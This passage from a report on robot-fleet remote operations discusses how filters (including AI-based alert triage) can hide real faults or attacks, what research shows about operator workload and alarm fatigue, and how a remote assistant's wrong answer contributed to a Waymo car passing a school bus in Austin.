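The common methods failed partly because the models treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. When searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts. A robot that has lost its network connection also sends no error messages, so a filter that works this way would dismiss an alert because the robot had gone silent. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

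In the stricter method, one model proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than passing it on. The method lost only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to people. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have lost five attack alerts, compared with roughly seven for the stricter method. Nobody could have chosen those rules without already knowing which alerts were attacks, but the result is still weak evidence of how the method would handle a wider variety of problems.

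A similar filter might miss fewer real problems in a robot fleet, because broken robots, unlike attackers, don't try to look harmless. None of the robot studies covered here has measured this.

### When a filter hides a new fault

Suppose the fifth robot in the lobby kept losing track of its position because its laser sensor had come loose. A broader, hastily written rule could have hidden every alert near a blocked lift, including this robot's position alerts. A filter that learns from past alerts can also gradually start hiding position alerts if they have nearly always cleared without help. The operator would then not find out about loose sensors until a robot hit a door.

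Canale measured a similar effect. Some of the detection rules in the simulation had learned to suppress warnings that occurred during normal activity. This tuning cut detections of new types of attack by two-thirds. A complete system with Google's Gemini 4 as the final filter found 57 to 61 percent of attacks in ordinary tests, but only 17 percent of attacks whose types had been held back from the tuning.

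One safeguard is to decide in advance which alerts the model is not allowed to dismiss. In Canale's complete system, a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to people, so 80 percent of the detected attacks reached them regardless of the model's conclusions. In three simulated networks, the model wrongly dismissed none of the 25 remaining attacks it had to judge, but it dismissed four attacks in three new ones. A robot company could apply such a rule to collisions, lost connections and any robot stopped in a road.

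Staff should also check a sample of the suppressed alerts. The Energy Institute recommends sampling how operators dealt with alarms, and the same practice would work for alarms they never saw. But a small random sample finds rare faults slowly. If a filter hides 1,000 alerts a day, one of them from a new fault, and staff check 20 at random each day, they have only a 13 percent chance of finding the fault within a week. If 50 of the 1,000 are of kinds not seen in the past month, including the new fault's alert, and staff draw their 20 from those, the chance rises to 97 percent. Checking only unfamiliar alerts would miss the loose laser, because its message is familiar, so a company needs both kinds of sample.

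All of this requires the filter to keep what it hides. IEC counts an alarm log and a long-term archive as parts of the alarm system, and the stricter method that Tsegai and colleagues tested kept its evidence in a record that the models could add to but not rewrite. Full recordings from robots are too large to keep forever, but a company could keep every text log message, along with the camera and laser data from a few minutes before and after each alert, including suppressed alerts. The margin should be generous, given how late some of the times in the Volvo reports were.

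The raw log also lets engineers test a filter before they switch it on. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out how a proposed change would have affected the past month or year of alarms. For a fleet, engineers should count the known incidents the filter would have hidden and measure how much later the others would have reached an operator. Researchers without a fleet could do parts of this work with the public dataset from *Autonomous mobile robot operations logistics* (2026), which covers robot jobs, dispatch events and robot states from nine work shifts.

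Past incidents include only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so a filter can pass this test and still hide a new one. Engineers can make the test harder by leaving one type of fault out of the filter's training data, as Canale did with attacks, or by adding an invented fault to a real recording. For example, they could replay the ten minutes when the bed was in the lift doors and simulate a loose laser on one of the waiting robots. If that robot's position alert never reaches the screen, the suppression rule is too broad.

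## What do too many alerts, or too few, do to operators?

Even when software filters alerts well, the result depends on the operator who receives them. An operator who gets too many may answer late or without looking properly, and one who gets too few may stop paying attention. Researchers have studied both problems for decades, but mostly in drone control, air traffic control and hospitals, and hardly at all among people who answer calls from delivery or cleaning robots.

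### Measuring workload

The most common measure of workload is the NASA-TLX questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration, and researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score. The questionnaire is easy to give, but because people fill it in afterwards, it can't be used to adjust an operator's work as it happens, as Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. The score also covers the whole task, so it doesn't separate five very hard minutes from two calm hours.

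A combined workload score can hide differences in its components. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality interface for managing several robots with plain teleoperation. Overall workload was almost identical, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale, but people using mixed reality reported more mental demand (3.1 against 2.5) and less frustration (1.6 against 2.5). They also tended to send the robots to search different areas, while those using teleoperation often drove one robot at a time.

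Researchers can also give people a secondary task, such as answering chat messages, and treat slow or wrong answers as a sign that the main job is taking up their attention. But the extra task adds to their workload, and some people neglect it.

Response times are easy for a company to collect because its software already logs them. But the time from a robot's call to the operator's first command includes the wait in the queue. To measure the operator's own speed, the company also needs to record the time from when the call opens on the screen to the first command. Even then, a very fast response may only mean that the operator barely looked at the call.

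Heart and eye sensors monitor operators continuously without interrupting them. But heart rate rises with stress and physical effort as well as mental effort, and pupils also react to screen brightness. An eye tracker records where operators looked, but not whether they understood what they saw.

### How many robots can one person watch?

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to twelve, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), partly because researchers had mixed up monitoring vehicles with fixing their problems. The paper's simulator study tested only monitoring. Twenty-four people each watched three to nine driverless vehicles in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England, and passed any that seemed to need help to a separate operator.

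Supervisors' situation awareness was best with five vehicles, and their monitoring was best with five to seven. They could handle nine for a while without performing significantly worse. With only three, they began to micromanage and handed over vehicles that needed no help, so unnecessary calls can come from bored supervisors as well as overcautious robots.

Coventry University summarises the result as five vehicles per person. That looks very low compared with the ratios in working fleets, but the people in those fleets do different work.

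| Work | Machines per person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watching every vehicle for trouble | 5–7 | Simulator, 24 people |
| Answering calls from Baemin's delivery robots | more than 20 | Company figure, working fleet |
| Advising Waymo's taxis on request | about 43 | Company figures, working fleet |

The last two figures are staffing levels, and neither company has published a measure of its operators' workload. The simulator result is a better guide for a company that wants someone to watch its robots and catch missed calls. Pavement robots move more slowly than cars, so one person could perhaps watch more of them, but nobody has shown how many more.

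The number of robots can also change during a shift. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people online a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour and rate their workload. People tended to rate a swarm as harder when it had shrunk by two drones than when its size had stayed the same. When it had grown slightly, they rated it as no harder, or easier. These effects disappeared when the size changed by eight or more drones.

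Hunt and colleagues interpret this as effort left over from the larger swarm. A simpler explanation is that people gave each rating close to their previous one, which would produce both effects. Either way, small changes in swarm size hardly affected accuracy, so the study is weak evidence that operators need time to recover after a few robots leave their fleet.

Operators who work as a team may finish faster and feel less workload when they sit together. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), eight pairs of people operated several robots together. Pairs in the same room with a shared display took 293 seconds to finish a mission and rated their workload at an average of 38.2 on the NASA-TLX. With the same display but in separate places, they took 352 seconds and averaged 57.7. A company that pools operators from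 several sites to shorten queues could lose some of the benefit if those operators all work from home.

Most participants in such experiments are also beginners. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise one simulated robot exploring tunnels (*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 2026). Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to intervene, so a staffing limit based on tests with students may not suit experienced operators.

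### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US military research agency, tested much larger groups outdoors in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for printed tags that stood for people, explosives and information. On the main test days, a commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, all shown in a virtual-reality headset.

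The commander gave a group of vehicles an order, such as "survey this building," rather than steering them. Software could choose which vehicles to use and plan their routes. Adams compares this to a quarterback calling a play, according to Oregon State University. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, built for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

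Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached that level, or about 3 percent. That equals about half an hour in 17 hours.

The overload came in bursts. When DARPA brought visitors to watch, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16 percent of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Some peaks came while the commander was dealing with vehicles that had blocked one another or trying to work out which were still active. The longest lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, during a check of which vehicles could continue and which needed new batteries.

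So the commanders could manage about a hundred vehicles while most of them followed a plan, but had more trouble when many needed separate attention. An operator on call for a service fleet mostly has to help robots individually. Delivery robots go to different addresses and get stuck for different reasons, so one order will seldom free several of them.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system and had used it for years. Other staff changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed on orders. Adams told the Corvallis Advocate that the work was a first step towards one person being responsible for very large numbers of delivery drones, not "a final solution".

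The measurements had gaps too. No eye tracker would fit with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from an earlier model for visual workload. One commander considered visual workload the largest part of the job. Using a fixed value for it may partly explain why the software never found a commander underloaded, since this keeps the total from falling very low. The noise meter also failed in every session.

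Different measures of workload sometimes disagreed. At 10:43 on the visitors' day, the commander's workload was 39 by the commander's own ratings but 61 by the sensors. The software also classed the commander's physical workload as overload, although the job took little physical effort. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which affect heart rate and breathing. A robot company that used a wristband to detect overload could make the same mistake whenever an operator was nervous.

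### What draws an operator's eye

An operator watching several feeds has to notice a problem before responding to it. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, studied what makes people look from one robot to another. Twelve people with no relevant expertise each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots doing household tasks or searching a hallway, with three camera views per robot. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and they then replayed some of their gaze shifts and explained them.

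Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score for each activity by dividing its share of gaze shifts towards a robot by its share of the time. If a robot spent 10 percent of the time grasping objects but grasping drew 20 percent of the shifts, the score would be 2. Fine arm and gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1. Scores were below 1 for driving and standing still.

This makes it risky to rely on a person watching the feeds to find stuck robots. A stuck delivery robot usually stands still, and that kind of behavior attracted less attention. One participant was bored when a robot got stuck and became interested again when it seemed to discover something. A busy robot could easily keep an operator's attention while the one beside it blocked a doorway, so the stationary robot needs an alert that works even when nobody is looking at its feed.

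People differed in which actions drew their gaze. Agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), but 0.54 to 0.70 among people watching the same type of scene. Zhou and colleagues want designers to use gaze records to adapt screens and robot behavior to each operator, but they have not yet tested whether this helps anyone notice problems sooner.

The study cannot show how operators would divide their attention in a working fleet, because participants received no alerts and never had to rescue a robot. They also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which may have changed where they looked. Their explanations are uncertain too. One person could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". A company could also use an eye tracker to monitor its staff, so Zhou and colleagues recommend limits on how long the recordings are kept and who can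 see them.

### False alarms and missed calls

Needless calls for help affect operators differently from missed ones. Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means leaving the machine alone while it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed alerts to reduce reliance.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students, who did a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system for faults. An automated aid warned them of faults, but it gave some students many false alarms and missed many faults for others. Misses seemed to affect only reliance. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

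After robots have repeatedly failed to call for help when they needed it, an operator may start checking robots that seem fine. A log of calls would not include the time spent checking, so utilisation can look low while the operator works hard. The experiment suggests that many needless calls could have the same effect. If so, lowering the escalation threshold would not necessarily reassure operators. The experiment measured how errors affected students, but did not measure the consequences of the errors themselves.

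Professionals sometimes react differently from students. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that American controllers received on the job, warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 percent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored genuine ones or responded to them later. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

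The controllers could do that because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. An operator on call sees little of a robot's situation before opening its call, and so may not do as well as the controllers did. On the other hand, the operator has to open a call to judge it needless, and the robot usually stays in the queue until somebody responds. Alert fatigue may therefore lead operators to approve requests quickly after a long run of approvals, more than it leads them to ignore calls.

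### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best field evidence, because patient monitors record every alarm. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms over 31 days in five intensive care units at one American hospital. These included 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Experts checked more than 12,000 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that about 89 percent were false.

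Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses at work. They found that 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. Fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, because a very sick patient sets off more alarms and keeps the nurse busier.

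A larger study by Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017), *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, covered 11,745 alarms from 100 children. Only 50 of the alarms needed action. Nurses typically responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about a minute and to other alarms in about ten minutes. Response times grew by around 15 percent with each hour of the shift, a rate that would roughly triple them over eight hours.

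The nurses were still listening, but they had learned which alarms usually mattered, so they risked missing a serious problem that set off one of the others. A robot company could use this kind of learning by giving calls from roads and fire exits their own sound, as long as it keeps that sound rare. If robot operators' response times grow in the same way, that would be a reason for shorter shifts than Cognicept's round-the-clock rota might suggest.

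Remote operators have some advantages over nurses. Answering calls is their main job, whereas a nurse may be giving one patient an injection when another's monitor sounds two rooms away. Nurses also learn that waiting often works, because many monitor alarms stop by themselves, for instance when a child lies still again, whereas a robot with a wheel stuck in a drain will keep calling for help.

The hospital evidence applies more directly to people who deal with robots between other duties, such as a hotel receptionist who gets robot alerts on a phone, or the café worker in Seoul who could not keep up with a beeping delivery app. They have other people waiting, which gives them good reason to leave an alert unanswered. They may suffer from alert fatigue long before remote operators do, and a company that measures only its remote operators would miss it.

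### When calls are rare

Too little work also causes problems. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) urged researchers to consider the full range of air traffic controllers' workload, from low to high. The main worry is that people lose vigilance, noticing less the longer they watch for something that seldom happens.

Researchers disagree about why operators' attention lapses. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) contrast two views in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays that give people no sense of control, a problem that real workplaces need not have. Warm and colleagues argue that automation itself makes lapses more likely, however good the display, because it leaves people watching instead of acting. A better display could solve much of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm and colleagues are right, a company would do better to give operators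 other work and call them when needed.

In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), thirty people each managed four simulated military vehicles for four hours, much longer than most experiments last. The vehicles crossed the map very slowly, and software prompted participants for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room, where they could use the internet, read magazines, eat snacks and talk to each other while a camera recorded them.

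The required work took up only 1.9 percent of their time, but they were busy for 11.4 percent. They spent the rest of that busy time checking and changing plans that needed no attention. How often the software asked for decisions did not significantly affect how long they were busy, which suggests that they were seeking a comfortable level of activity. Some of this extra work helped them find targets, but it also made the automatic tracking of targets work less well. The supervisors in the Coventry simulator who had too few vehicles may have been doing something similar when they passed on cars that were driving normally.

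Participants gave the screen their full attention 34 percent of the time, kept an eye on it while doing something else 22 percent of the time, and were completely distracted the other 44 percent. They spent less of their time fully attentive as the four hours went on.

Yet some distracted operators still performed well. According to *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (2013), the published version of the study, four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer, who switched regularly between the task and other things, scored only 1 percent below the best. Operators generally responded to prompts faster as the session went on, even though their attention declined.

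This supports keeping operators on call much more than it supports relying on them to notice robots that do not call for help. The study was a simulation with a $250 prize for the best score, and paid operators may behave differently after many night shifts.

Adding alerts to keep people awake has mixed results. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with extra alerts and one without. The results suggest that extra alerts can help people who are distracted for long periods, but may not suit those who can stay focused. Since needless alerts also weaken people's response to real ones, a company should be wary of sending extra alerts to everyone. A useful side job, such as checking a sample of suppressed alerts, would keep an operator occupied without false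 alarms.

Operators who are rarely called can also lose skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the controls and read the instruments reasonably well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Similarly, a robot operator could remember how to use the joystick but become slow at working out which way a lost robot is facing.

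Even a busy operator gets little practice at unusual problems. If one call in 10,000 comes from a robot lying across a fire exit, an operator who takes 120 calls a shift would see this about once every 83 shifts, or about every four months of full-time work. Replaying recorded incidents as training exercises would give operators more practice and let the company measure how they respond without putting anyone at risk.

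### Is 70 percent utilisation a safe ceiling?

Planners often say that operators should be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis, 2011) traces the figure to several studies. Schmidt (1978) modelled air traffic control as a queue and found that delays grew rapidly as utilisation rose from 65 to 75 percent. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people redirecting simulated cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70 percent. Cummings and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect in people controlling several drones.

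The first of these results can occur even if the operator works as quickly and as well as before. By the large-fleet queueing formula, robots wait an average of 3 minutes 43 seconds for a lone operator with two-minute calls at 65 percent utilisation, and 6 minutes at 75 percent. There is no threshold at 70 percent, and operators who share a queue can be busier than that before waits grow long.

People seem to add delays of their own. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) tested 74 people in a simulation with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. When people were busier, they switched their attention more slowly, so vehicles waited longer. Adding this effect to a computer model made its predictions more accurate. A staffing plan that uses only a queueing formula will therefore be too optimistic about busy periods, although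 the result does not establish that performance drops suddenly at 70 percent.

Lee and colleagues looked for the effect within short bursts of work. Twenty-eight students with no air traffic control experience set the speeds of simulated aircraft to avoid collisions. They worked for 75 seconds to 4 minutes at a time, with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds, so that work filled 90 percent of each cycle of break and work. At every point, the researchers calculated utilisation as the share of time spent working since the start of the latest break, so 15 seconds of work after a 30-second break gives 33 percent.

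Errors rose steadily with utilisation, with no sudden change at 70 percent. The fitted line gives an error rate of 28 percent at 33 percent utilisation, 33 percent at 70 percent utilisation and 36 percent at 90 percent utilisation. Errors did not build up from one cycle to the next, and the length of the breaks made no significant difference when total utilisation was the same.

This usefully challenges the idea of a sharp limit, but it does not show that 90 percent utilisation is safe. Utilisation in the experiment rose with the time since the last break, so either could have caused the errors. Each trial lasted at most 20 minutes, too short to show much about how operators perform in the seventh hour of a shift. All the students worked at 90 percent overall, so there was no group with an easier session to compare them with.

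The figure also depends on what counts as being busy. Hart's measure left out time spent only watching the screen, and most call logs would too. An operator who answers calls for 40 percent of a shift is well below the ceiling and could have an easy day if they are free between calls, but they get no rest if they spend that time anxiously watching 20 camera feeds.

For a lone operator, 70 percent is a reasonable first guess for the maximum workload to plan for, mainly because of the queue. It is not a proven safety limit, and none of these studies tested it in a working service fleet. A company could use its own records to test whether operators take longer on open calls in busy hours than in quiet ones, and whether robots more often need help again soon afterward. It would need to compare individual hours, because the average can be acceptable even when operators are overloaded at dinner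 time.

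## How often is the operator's answer wrong, and why?

Even a rested operator who answers quickly can be wrong. Companies that use remote assistance check for mistakes, but none of the seven that answered Senator Markey gave an error rate in the letters his office published. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, says it investigates its operators' errors and may change its tools or procedures as a result (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla describes random audits in which senior staff judge whether an operator took the right action.

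The error rate in a random audit is the number of mistakes divided by the number of calls checked. If auditors found no mistakes in 300 random calls, the company could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 answers were wrong.

The error rate also depends on which calls the company counts. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. Suppose the cars send 1,000 questions and use only 100 of the answers, two of which are wrong. The error rate is then 0.2 percent of all questions but 2 percent of the answers used. Rates also go out of date as the questions change. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now.

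An auditor who sees the same misleading picture as the operator may make the same mistake. The best-documented wrong answer was discovered in a city whose school buses have their own cameras.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. Texas law required oncoming vehicles to stop, and a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first to do so.

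The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes a remote assistant's wrong answer in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). After the Waymo stopped, three cars passed the school bus. The Waymo then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo before the assistant answered no. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo did the same. There was no crash.

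This account is preliminary, and the agency had not determined a probable cause when it published it in March. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstated the findings. The investigation now also covers another passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. No finding on the cause seems to have appeared by early December, which is consistent with Koopman's estimate in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months.

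Waymo's software had already caused similar incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal road-safety regulator, explains that cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, before the January case. But most of the incidents known to the regulator also happened after the update, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The assistant's answer may therefore be only part of the explanation in the January case.

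### Why might the assistant have said no?

The question, as recorded, was poorly worded. It combined two questions, so "no" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. Nothing in the wording indicated that the car would drive on after a "no". The NTSB has not published what the assistant meant or what else was on the screen.

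Four cars are also on record as passing the bus before the operator answered. This was weak evidence that the bus's signals were off, because drivers copy one another and often pass buses illegally, but somebody watching might have assumed that the drivers could see the signals were off. Austin's school district reported thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet.

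The traffic may have influenced the assistant, but this is conjecture. A Reuters report in The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), stated that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo to ask its question, but the NTSB gives only a sequence of events and does not make clear whether the question came before or after the first three cars.

The assistant may also have had a narrow or unclear view, but the NTSB does not describe the pictures. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace* (2023) cites research from 2001 in which people watching remotely by video did badly at identifying objects and working out directions. A still picture taken between flashes of the bus's lights could have shown them dark, but it should have shown the stop arms unless a passing car hid them.

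The record contains nothing about time pressure or habit, though there are reasons to suspect both. Waymo scores its assistants on "correctness and handling time", which gives them a reason to hurry, and says they answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that before helping, a remote operator checks and confirms the request, connects to the vehicle and assesses the scene. An assistant who answers in a few seconds has little time to assess the scene. Assistants may also learn that their answers rarely matter, because the cars usually resolve the question first.

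Tired operators may make more mistakes, and companies' working hours differ. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, assistants get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and their shifts last less than eight hours. Aurora's shifts last 12 hours. Without error rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the longer shifts lead to more wrong answers.

Experiments on workload do not show how quickly a person can safely answer a question like the one in Austin. *Introducing ROADS* is closer to remote assistance. Its 23 participants handled up to four requests for guidance at once, but they were choosing paths, which is a different task from judging whether a bus's lights are flashing.

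None of the seven letters reports a test of how speed or wording affects accuracy. A company could run one by replaying recorded calls whose correct answers it knows. Half the operators would see "Is this a school bus with active signals?" and the other half "Is a stop arm out or a red light flashing?" If the true error rates were 4 and 2 percent, the company would need about 1,140 answers to each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 seconds an answer, the test would take about 13 hours of operators' time. The company could use the same recordings to test time limits, or whether operators make more mistakes when the software shows them a suggested answer. Testing suggested answers matters for companies such as Motional, whose cars send a proposed plan along with the request.

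### Delay and overseas staff

A slow connection probably did not cause the Austin error. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's American centres. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would normally have shown them. No published evidence shows that the connection was much slower than usual that morning, though it could have been.

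The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from the other companies. A dash means that its report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
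| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

These delays matter most in teleoperation. In 250 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 metres, while a pavement robot at 5 km/h travels 35 centimetres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. If a robot has stopped to wait for an answer, the seconds the operator spends looking at the scene usually matter far more than the delay.

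Markey's office also criticises Waymo for placing half its assistants in the Philippines, citing the longer delay, possible differences in data-protection law, and the fact that these assistants need only a Philippine driving licence. In its letter, Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to staff in the United States. It also argues that delay depends more on the route through the network than on distance, since its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart.

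As Markey's office points out, Waymo's figures show that the overseas connection is slower, but an extra 100 milliseconds each way matters little when the car is standing still. The objection about licences is more serious for questions that require knowledge of American traffic law, but the Austin question required the assistant only to recognise a school bus and see whether its signals were on.

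An operator in Michigan gave the wrong answer, so moving all the work to the United States would not have prevented it. But one error at an American centre does not show that the overseas centres are equally accurate. Waymo would have to publish each centre's error rate on the same kinds of question to show whether they are.

### Can a robot reject a wrong answer?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt such assurances.

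The assurances are more believable for some kinds of advice than for others. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could detect the cyclist with its own sensors. In Austin, the car asked for a fact that its software had apparently not determined. If nothing was in its path, a collision check would not have stopped it, and it would have needed other evidence to reject the "no".

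The car may have had such evidence, since it had stopped for the bus. Software can combine its own estimate with the operator's answer instead of replacing one with the other. Let p be the chance, judging by the robot's sensors, that the signals are on. Let m be the chance that an operator wrongly answers no when they are on, and r the chance that the operator correctly answers no when they are off. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is

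pm / (pm + (1 − p)r).

Suppose operators are right 98 percent of the time in both cases, so m is 2 percent and r is 98 percent.

| Chance that the signals are on, from sensors alone | Chance after the operator answers no |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

In the last two cases the car should stay where it is. Even 2 percent may be too high when children could be crossing and waiting causes only a short delay. The calculation assumes that operators are as accurate in scenes that confuse the software as they are in other scenes. If glare hides the lights from both the operator and the software, m is higher and the operator's answer should count for less. The NTSB has not published the car's own estimate or how its software used the answer.

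A slower robot also cannot always detect a wrong answer. A hotel robot can reject a path that goes through a wall, but if it asks which floor it is on, it needs some other clue, such as the CoBots' ceiling markers, to tell that the reply is wrong.

### What better answers would cost

Suppose a fleet's operators answer 1,000 questions a day and spend 15 seconds on each, for a total of 250 minutes. The table compares four remedies, using invented but plausible figures.

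| Remedy | Assumption | Extra operator time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Wider view and a short video clip | 5 seconds more per question | 83 minutes |
| An "unsure" button | 5% of questions go to a senior colleague for a minute each | 50 minutes |
| Second opinion on dangerous questions | 5% of questions, 15 seconds each | 13 minutes |
| Robot compares the answer with its sensors | 2% of questions go back for another 15-second look | 5 minutes |

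A video clip would show a flashing light that a still picture could miss. It might also show four cars driving past, which could strengthen a misleading suggestion. Adding a clip only to the dangerous 5 percent of questions would cut the extra time to about four minutes.

An "unsure" button is easy to build, but operators will use it only if doing so doesn't hurt their scores. Rewarding short handling times would discourage them from pressing it, while punishing every mistake might lead them to press it constantly. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, which could make its staff more cautious. The robot also needs a safe response to "unsure", which for a car already stopped at a school bus is to keep waiting.

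A second operator may catch fewer mistakes than expected, because both operators look at the same pictures and may make the same mistakes. If each gave a wrong "no" 2 percent of the time, independently, both would be wrong once in 2,500 cases. If the second operator repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would be wrong once in 100. The second operator should at least not see the first answer, and the robot should go only if both agree that it is safe. A second operator must also be free, which is harder to arrange in a small team.

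Checking the answer against the robot's sensors takes the least operator time, but it helps little when the sensors caused the doubt. Information from another source would help more. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used the bus positions available in online tracking apps to avoid school buses. School Bus Fleet describes HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, a product that lets a stopped school bus warn approaching drivers electronically. With such a warning, a car could overrule an operator's mistaken "no" without asking anybody again. Similarly, a hospital delivery robot could confirm which floor it is on with the lift's control system.

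A company with slow robots can limit the more expensive remedies to a few questions, such as whether a road is clear to cross. If an operator wrongly tells a cleaning robot that an aisle is clear, the robot will normally detect the obstruction, stop and call again, which takes another 15 seconds.

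## What happens when much of a fleet calls at once?

A second opinion or a longer look at the scene is possible only if an operator has time. On the evening of 20 December 2025, Waymo's operators in effect ran out of time because a power cut in San Francisco had caused the same uncertainty in many of the company's cars.

### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power at 1:09 p.m. The outage peaked about two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

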